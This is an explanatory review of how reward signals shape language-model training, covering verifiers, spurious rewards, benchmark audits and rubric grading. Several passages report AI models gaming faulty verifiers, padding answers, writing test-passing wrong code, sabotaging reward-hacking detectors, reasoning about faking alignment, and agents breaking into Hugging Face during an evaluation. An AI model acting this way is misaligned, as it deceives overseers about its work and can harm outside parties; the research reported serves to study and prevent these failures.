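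A model, not people, judged the chat replies, and it may favor the same kinds of replies as the reward model. When Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, chat training still led, but by 21.9 to 8.9 instead of 61.2 to 29.9.

They also applied the two rewards one after the other. Training on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave 83.2 on MATH500, the highest of any run with the smaller Qwen model, and 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. In the opposite order, the mathematics stage cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2. The two-stage runs had twice as much training, which may partly explain the 83.2. A single run on mixed mathematics and chat prompts, with the reward model scoring both, gave 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. When the verifier scored the mathematics half instead, the results were 81.0 and 46.5.

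### Why chat training improved mathematics

Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may itself encode some knowledge of correctness. This is plausible, because people who compare two answers usually prefer the right one, and a network trained to predict their choices will learn some of the signs of a right answer. If so, the experiment replaced an exact check with an approximate one rather than removing it. The suggestion fits the runs where the reward model scored mathematics problems. It fits the chat run less well, because only about 220 of the chat prompts (4.4 per cent) concerned mathematics or statistics.

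The other likely explanation is that the models had already gained the ability in pretraining, and almost any sensible reward would draw it out. The programming scores suggest this. The mathematics prompts included almost no programming, yet training on them raised HumanEval from 58.5 to 82.9 in the smaller model and from 32.9 to 87.2 in the larger one. A few hours of training on algebra problems can't have taught the models Python. The gains also came early. After training on only 1,000 chat prompts, the model scored 76.4 on MATH500 and as high on HumanEval as it did with 5,000.

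Some of the abilities that the training drew out were very basic, such as ending a reply. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, the untrained model ran into the length limit in 25.6 per cent of its replies, compared with 3.2 per cent after mathematics training with the verifier and 1.4 per cent after chat training. Yin and colleagues attribute the MATH500 gains to better reasoning, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent of answers to about 20 per cent, while formatting errors were rare throughout. But they count endless repetition and replies that only restate the problem as reasoning errors, so part of the improvement may be that the model learned to finish its answers.

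Yin and colleagues did not include a run with meaningless rewards, which would have shown how much of the gain required any judgement. Another group had already tried such a run on older Qwen models.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, using group-relative training with successively worse rewards. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH500 before this training.

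| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to a single problem, used over and over | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

This comparison is close to an ideal test of the weak form of the claim, and most of the bad checks worked nearly as well as the good one on this model. But the wrong, random and box-only rewards nearly always failed on models outside the Qwen family. OLMo2, whose developers publish its training data, made significant gains only with rewards for correct answers, and some Llama models got worse with meaningless rewards.

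Shao and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference in how the models behaved before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These solutions were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with the bad rewards raised the share of solutions with code to around 90 per cent or more, and accuracy rose with it.

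They then tested whether using code was a cause of the improvement. Without any training, forcing each reply to begin with a sentence about using Python raised the model's accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, but lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. The box-only reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it excluded answers with code, while correct rewards still helped under that restriction. With correct rewards and no restriction, the use of code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that the model was learning something it did not learn from the other rewards.

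Training with a wrong answer key could help because many wrong answers are close to right and come from mostly sound reasoning, and the model must still reach a definite answer to earn the reward. It is harder to explain how rewards assigned by coin flip could help, because they carry no information about the answer.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to the cap that group-relative training puts on each round of updates. Suppose the cap is 20 per cent in either direction. Once a token's probability has risen by more than that, only penalties affect it, and once it has fallen by more than that, only rewards do. With random rewards, the cap therefore tends to pull probabilities back towards where they started the round. But a token that starts at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, so the cap only pushes it up, whereas a token that starts at 0.1 can cross both limits.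 Over many rounds, the model does more of whatever it already did most, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B meant writing Python. When the researchers removed the cap, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although individual runs could rise or fall by chance.

### The dispute over contamination

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation for Qwen's gains, that the model had already seen the test problems. When shown the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for 3.8 per cent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports these figures. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also tried random and inverted rewards on a newly made benchmark, where only correct rewards gave stable gains.

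The results from Shao and colleagues on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, support the same conclusion. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to locate the network layers where bad rewards switch on memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes its conclusion.

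Memorisation may not fully explain these gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probabilities. It reports that its training problems do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, though the test problems could still have been in the pretraining text. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that bad rewards helped a Llama model on two of the kinds of task it tried, so the match between model and task may matter more than the model family. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematics problems but did little for its MATH score when they were general chat. Yin's chat prompts did raise mathematics scores, which hints that the reward model supplied something random rewards do not, although the Qwen models were different.

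*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, caps and models. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues themselves say that Qwen's large gains from random rewards do not reflect real improvements in capability.

Training on a single problem raises similar doubts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) introduces the method and reports that much of the gain comes from fixing the format of answers. Putting the example in the prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 51.0 to 75.4 per cent. The paper maintains that training on the example adds something that neither the prompt nor a format reward provides.

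These experiments are consistent with the weak form of the claim, since the bad rewards failed on most other models and on newer problems. But they weaken some of the evidence for it. If a Qwen model improves on an old benchmark after training with a verifier, that is little evidence of the verifier's effect unless the same model was also trained with a bad one.

### Rewarding the majority answer

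If a model gets a problem right more often than it gives any one wrong answer, its most common answer can replace the answer key. *TTRL* (2025) introduced this method as *test-time reinforcement learning*. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, a program treats the most common answer as correct, and every attempt that gives that answer earns the reward. The model can train on the test questions because the method doesn't need their answers.

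Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets 15 four times, 12 three times and 9 once. With the most common answer rewarded as correct, group-relative training gives each 15 an advantage of +1 and every other answer −1. This makes the model more reliable if 15 is right, but if 12 is right, it makes the correct answer rarer and the next vote even more likely to pick a wrong one.

Test-time reinforcement learning can continue until the correct answer disappears. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the stage at which a correct answer loses its majority and the reward becomes unreliable. Its remedy tracks how dominant the most common answer to each problem is and how often that answer changes, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026)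 uses outside tools to correct popular wrong answers, which restores some of the checking that the method had removed. Hard problems are the most at risk because, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, their correct answer is often not the most frequent one, and the majority may share a systematic mistake.

If the program took the vote once, before training, and the model then learned to give the winning answer every time, the model's accuracy would equal that of the original vote. Any further progress has to come from new votes producing correct answers to questions that earlier votes got wrong. When Shao and colleagues tried the method on ten models, it worked consistently on the Qwen family but often brought no gain on others.

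Majority voting takes few resources and no human judgement, but it is correct only where the model is already mostly right. The vote can't reveal that the model's most common answer is wrong, whereas a game of Go can reveal that the move a program plays most often loses.

### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

Even training with a correct verifier may only make a model more consistent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. To estimate it, they drew *n* answers, counted the *c* correct ones and calculated

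pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If two answers out of ten are right, pass@1 is 0.2. For pass@3, there are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them contain no right one, so the result is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

Training can raise a model's score on a test when it gets one attempt per problem but lower the score when it gets many. Suppose a test has two problems. The untrained model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B.

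| Attempts | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossing for mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 on training problems | Pass@1 on test problems | Pass@256 on test problems |
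|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, the model mostly improved on problems it had trained on, while the share of test problems it could solve in 256 attempts kept falling. This decline was less consistent across training methods, and three of the six matched or slightly beat the untrained model's 69.1 on the test problems.

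On AIME 2024, an untrained Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the untrained model had missed, but failed four that the untrained model had solved.

Guessing could inflate these figures. AIME problems have only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would have about a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. They could assess six problems that the untrained model had solved, and five of these had at least one sound solution. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

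"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concludes that training with verifiable rewards makes good answers more likely but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add some, since a Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat the original Qwen model at every number of attempts. The paper attributes the limit of verifiable rewards to the starting point, because AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, while a language model starts from what pretraining made likely and is rarely rewarded for departing from it.

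Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct, so using those answers requires someone who can recognise the correct one. A user with a verifier can get the untrained model's 69 per cent by making all 256 attempts, but a user who has no verifier and asks once gets 10 per cent from the untrained model and 28 per cent from the trained one. So even if Yue and colleagues are right, the training is valuable, because it lets people get in one attempt more of the correct answers that a verifier had to pick out during training.

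### Longer runs

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would take a model beyond its starting point. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight slightly improved their results at high *k*, but these stayed below the starting model's. In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported ProRL, a longer run of more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Their model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved some problems that its starting version had failed in every sampled attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and on some mathematics tests the range of solvable problems still narrowed. The starting model had also been trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that controlling the order in which a model sees its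 training problems can also take it beyond its starting point.

Yin's results are mixed on this point. Across three AIME exams, the untrained model solved 33.3 per cent of problems within 32 attempts, compared with 38.9 per cent after mathematics training with the verifier and 36.7 per cent after chat training. On the newest exam, from 2026, the untrained model solved eleven problems, the mathematics-trained model nine and the chat-trained model eight. A difference of two or three problems could be due to chance, and in Yue's results the untrained model often needed more than 32 attempts to overtake the trained one.

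These experiments were all far smaller than the training runs behind the models that made verifiable rewards famous. Yin's model generated about 61,000 answers in each run, and Yue's about 460,000. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million and started from a model with 671 billion weights. Drawing out behaviour learned in pretraining may explain a rise from 8 to 14 per cent on AIME but not R1-Zero's much larger rise.

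Short runs also favour learned judges, because over-optimisation sets in only after heavier training. Yin and colleagues trained for 60 rounds, which may be too few for it to appear. They also limited training answers to about 3,000 tokens and left out long reasoning and tasks with many steps, which give a model more chances to exploit a judge's errors.

Repeating their comparison with as many answers as R1-Zero generated would take roughly nine to twelve days per run on the same eight-processor machine, if the answers stayed the same length. That would show whether a reward model works as well as a verifier over a long run, at least for a model with 4 billion weights.

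## When the check itself is wrong

Answer keys and test suites are proxies too, and they can accept wrong work or reject right work, so even mathematics and programming are verifiable only to a degree. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes verifiability with two error rates. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and the *false negative rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects.

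If the tests for a task reject every correct solution, all attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing from the task in group-relative training. If the tests instead accept a wrong solution, training makes the model more likely to produce it.

### Searching against an imperfect checker

When one candidate in 1,000 is right, a checker that passes every right candidate and 1 per cent of wrong ones still passes mostly wrong ones, and only 9.1 per cent of what passes is right. In general, if *p* is the share of candidates that are right and *f* is the false positive rate, then

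share of passing candidates that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

More search doesn't raise the share of passing candidates that are right. About 1.1 per cent of all candidates pass, so a program that keeps trying until one passes will need about 91 attempts on average, and the candidate it accepts will still have a 9.1 per cent chance of being right.

Running the check again helps only if its errors are random. If each run erred independently, requiring two passes would cut the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent and raise the share of passes that are correct to about 91 per cent. But as Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a wrong program that passes a test suite once will pass it every time.

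Training against the checker can raise the pass rate without raising the share of passing answers that are right. If training makes every passing answer 100 times as likely relative to the failing ones, the pass rate rises from 1.1 to 53 per cent, but still only 9.1 per cent of passing answers are right. With enough training, nearly every answer passes, and 91 per cent of those that pass are wrong. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this as its baseline, citing a known result that the ideal solution to training with a drift penalty, like the one used for InstructGPT, leaves the ratio between any two accepted answers unchanged.

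The mix gets worse if the system learns which wrong answers pass, because the false positive rate then rises on the answers it produces. The checker is the same in every row below.

| Candidates that are right | Wrong candidates that pass | Passing candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 18.2% |

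A checker's error rate measured before training may not hold afterwards, because the checker looks more reliable as the system gets better at the task and less reliable as the system gets better at fooling it.

### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 candidate tasks, with three checking each.

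In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
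- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4 per cent comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full set. The leading models it tested could also recall some of the original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced a required but unstated parameter.

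In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark whose public set has 731 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). Over the previous eight months, the best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent.

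Engineers working with Scale AI and Reflection AI later spent 404 hours on repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The 480 tasks divide by main fault as follows.

| Effect of the fault | Faults | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work fails | Unstated requirements (141), instructions that contradict the tests (15), faulty grading set-up (247) | 403 |
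| The task is too easy, or incomplete work passes | Instructions that give away the solution (22), weak tests (34) | 56 |
| Other | | 21 |

Tests that reject correct work are easier to notice than tests that accept wrong work, which may partly explain why the table contains more of them. When a strong model fails a task, somebody may look into why, but a wrong solution that passes looks like a success. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct work but miss those that accept wrong work.

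### Wrong work that passes

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for tests that accept wrong work. A language model tried to write code changes that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problems. Rajan then ran each passing change alongside the original fix to see whether they behaved differently.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, a change that behaved differently from the original fix passed the tests in 22.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 57.8 per cent for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. One such change adjusted security settings only for the exact file names used in the tests. Both attackers could see part of the original fix, which a model in training could not. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0 per cent. Some of the differences may also be harmless. Counting only differences in cases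 that the task description mentioned, the rates with part of the fix visible were 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5.

The tests were the same for both attackers. A test suite's false positive rate, or how often it accepts wrong work, therefore depends on how good the system being tested is at finding gaps in the tests.

Rajan also tried to get wrong solutions past the tests for 100 of the 642 tasks left in SWE-Bench Pro V2 after the repairs, and succeeded on 23. One of these solutions was a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. Tests with such flaws may still accept few wrong solutions in practice. Of 1,344 passing solutions that leading models had produced for another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9 per cent. The 0.9 per cent is a lower bound, and language models made the final judgements in both counts.

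### Reward hacking during training

*Countdown-Code* (2026) defines reward hacking as an attempt that earns the full proxy reward but no true reward. Researchers disagree about whether training on a faulty verifier makes such attempts more common or only preserves mistakes the model already made.

The clearest evidence that training can cause a model to game its verifier comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). In its puzzles, a model is given descriptions of trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passes. A strict verifier renames the trains first, so a list fails but a real rule still works. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model, changing only the verifier. The gap between the weak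 and strict scores appeared midway through training and kept growing in the copy trained with the weak verifier, but stayed near zero in the other.

Among the finished models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest. Sutton argues that general methods get better with more computation, and here some of the extra computation went into exploiting the check.

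Zhang found much less harm. Zhang trained two copies of a coding model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 short Python tasks, rewarding one copy with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with a stricter set of about 105. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and an audit of 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the strict tests confirmed 47.57 per cent as wrong. After 400 training steps, the copy trained on the strict tests was only 0.20 points better on new problems, with an upper bound of 0.75. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of rewarded wrong answers did not grow. This is evidence against the weak form of the claim, because a much better check brought almost no benefit, though only for small models and short training.

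Li and colleagues offer a possible reason for the disagreement. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13 per cent before training to 2.5 per cent. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16 per cent, roughly where it started given the variation between runs. With a larger step size, the share in this case rose by 60 percentage points.

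The network uses the same weights for every problem, so when training penalises an answer on the problems that reject it, the answer also becomes rarer on the one problem that accepts it. If every problem accepts the answer, no penalty makes it rarer. This pattern did not appear when each problem had its own copy of the network.

This explanation fits the two larger experiments. Listing the trains works on all of Helff's puzzles, while Zhang's wrong programs were mostly specific to one task. Li and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis, and their network had only about 100,000 weights. But their experiments suggest that counting a verifier's errors is not enough, because two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

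A developer can't tell from the reward alone which of these cases applies. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) built a task with an exact true score and trained a model on it using a flawed verifier, whose score the model could raise by padding its answers. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during such training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so somebody has to check a sample of answers by other means.

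### Misbehaviour beyond the tests

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that the effects of reward hacking can spread well beyond the task. They further trained a pretrained model on invented documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a success signal. They then used reinforcement learning on real Anthropic programming tasks that were vulnerable to these tricks.

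The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

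One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It then cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came largely from the model learning to do something its instructions implied was forbidden. Zhang notes that an honest mistake that happens to pass a weak test may not have the same effect. The researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks where the tricks worked, so the study shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does.

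OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the research nonprofit METR.

### Testing a verifier before training

A basic test of a verifier is to run it on two cases with known answers. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, used this test when building training tasks for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Each task's verifier had to give 0 to the computer's starting state and 1 to a state in which the task was complete. This catches verifiers that always pass, always fail or crash.

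Many bad verifiers correctly give 0 at the start of a task and 1 to the reference solution. Suppose the task is to save a report as a PDF file, and the verifier checks only whether a file with the right name exists. It would also give 1 to a blank file with that name. A verifier that required an exact copy of the reference file would score the start and the reference solution correctly too, but it would reject a correct report with a different creation date.

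Dan and colleagues confirmed that on all 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the original fix passes and an empty change fails. Rajan still got a wrong solution accepted on 23 of those tasks.

The Tencent team therefore added two more tests of the verifier. One changes a completed task into a plausible but wrong result, which the verifier should reject. The other completes the task in a different legitimate way, which the verifier should accept. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, whenever an engineer edited a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original fix had to solve the task from the new text. The edit was accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This can catch tests that reject correct work, but it can't show what wrong work they would accept.

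To find flaws in a verifier, someone has to look for wrong answers that it accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses *fuzzing*, which means giving a verifier many altered answers to see which wrong ones it accepts. Zhang used a simpler method, drawing 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counting those that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. The count predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. It did not predict how much harm those rewards would do.

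Repairs to a check need testing too. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, 61.9 per cent of the tests that ran properly rejected the original, correct fix. A language model also judged whether the tests that accepted the fix blocked the exploit. It was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that Rajan could settle by running the code.

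## Training on work that has no answer key, 2025 to 2026

Tasks such as giving medical advice or designing an application usually have no answer key, so developers have to create a way to score attempts before training can start. RLHF does this with a reward model, though Liu and colleagues warn that the model being trained may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried more structured scoring, using written criteria, graders trained on experts' marks, and, for forecasts, the actual outcomes of events.

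### Rubrics as Rewards

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each training question, usually with an expert's or a stronger model's answer to work from. During reinforcement learning, a second language model, the judge, decided whether each new answer met each criterion. The simplest version of the reward is

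reward = Σ w<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub> / Σ w<sub>j</sub>

where c<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and w<sub>j</sub> is the criterion's weight. The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a likely mistake.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

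| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains what the blood values mean | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
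| **Reward** | | **0.51** | **0.49** |

The dangerous answer scores slightly higher. A strict judge might give A no credit for its steps, since the full criterion also mentions adjusting the dose, and A would then score 0.38. Either way, the ranking depends on hand-chosen weights. Gunjal and colleagues also found fixed weights brittle. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This lets the judge mark an answer down heavily for one dangerous recommendation, but makes it harder to trace how the judge reached its rating.

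In the main experiments, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In one comparison, the team trained on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
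| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points to its plain rating, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The model's rubrics did about as well as rubrics written by people, so people didn't have to write them. But the model needed good reference answers, so much of the expert judgement still came from outside the training loop.

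GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this particular model scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less open to this problem because it has an answer key. Training with rubrics beat training with plain ratings by 7 per cent in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench. The smaller gain is consistent with some tailoring of answers to the grader, but the tests also differ in subject and format.

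Gunjal and colleagues describe a verifiable reward as a rubric with only one criterion. The formula is the same, but a program checks the criterion when there is an answer key, while a language model judges it here. The rubric makes judging easier by replacing "how good is this answer?" with specific questions such as "does it recommend about 150 mEq?". It improved the accuracy of every judge the researchers tested, and small judges gained the most. The method therefore uses a good answer and a language model to build an approximate verifier.

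That verifier covers only what the rubric's writer thought of. In another test, removing the criteria about likely mistakes left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. The team suggests this may be because language models are poor at predicting which mistakes to list. Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning behind a correct mathematical answer. It also describes a study in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards beat either alone.

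### Partial credit for web applications

A request for a small web application, such as a quiz or a budget planner, has many acceptable solutions. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Chinese company Ant Group to write such applications. People set the principles for the rubrics and the penalties, and a language model used them to write a rubric for each request. The model being trained saw the same expanded request that the rubric was based on. This guards against grading it on unstated requirements, a problem that spoiled many SWE-bench tasks.

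Claude Opus 4.8 judged each application by reading its code. The reward was 0 if the code had serious errors and 0.1 if the judge thought it would not run. Otherwise it was

reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − total penalties)

The deduction is 0.35 for a missing core feature, for example, and 0.12 for a rule that works incorrectly. An application with one fault of each kind scores 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.35 − 0.12), or about 0.62. The judge also identified the lines of code that probably caused each fault. When an application scored below its group's average, training penalized those lines three times as heavily as the rest.

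| Training | Pass rate on MiniAppBench |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.85% |
| Then a reward of 1 for meeting every requirement, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Then partial credit | 33.00% |
| Then partial credit and extra weight on faulty lines | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward had almost no benefit. When all eight attempts at a request miss something, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them, as with a mathematics problem it never solves. Partial credit can still rank those attempts. This supports Wei's view that a score is more useful when it can rank several solutions. It also shows that some tasks that seem to lack a verifier may only lack one that gives partial credit.

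MiniAppBench's scoring procedure is separate from the training reward, so the gain is unlikely to come only from producing work that Opus 4.8 rates highly. Scores also rose by 4.5 points on a second benchmark with different tasks. But the pass rate for tools fell from 31.6 to 24.1 per cent, so a higher reward did not mean better work in every category.

The judging is automatic but expensive. The settings allowed up to 2,000 rounds of 512 applications, which would take about a million calls to a leading commercial model. The judge also only predicted what the code would do, although a browser could have run it. Running the code would catch some wrong predictions, but somebody would still have to specify what each application should do and write tests for it.

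These gains can't be ranked against R1-Zero's gains on AIME because the tests differ in difficulty and in what a point means, and the models started from different levels. The fairest comparison is still the one by Yin and colleagues, in which a reward model nearly matched a verifier on mathematics.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a grader and a check on the grader

A model can learn to get high scores from its grader without doing the task, like the one that padded its answers in the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues. A grader that is itself a trained model can also learn to score well without grading properly if training rewards the wrong thing. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a language model to mark mathematical proofs, which have no answer key.

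The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians marked a sample of them, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal error. The grader learned to describe any faults and predict the mark, with a reward of

1 − |predicted mark − expert's mark|

A grader could earn full reward by predicting the right mark while inventing the faults. If the experts gave a proof 0.5, a grader that also gave it 0.5 would score 1, even if the gap it described did not exist. Its comments would then be useless to anyone trying to fix the proof.

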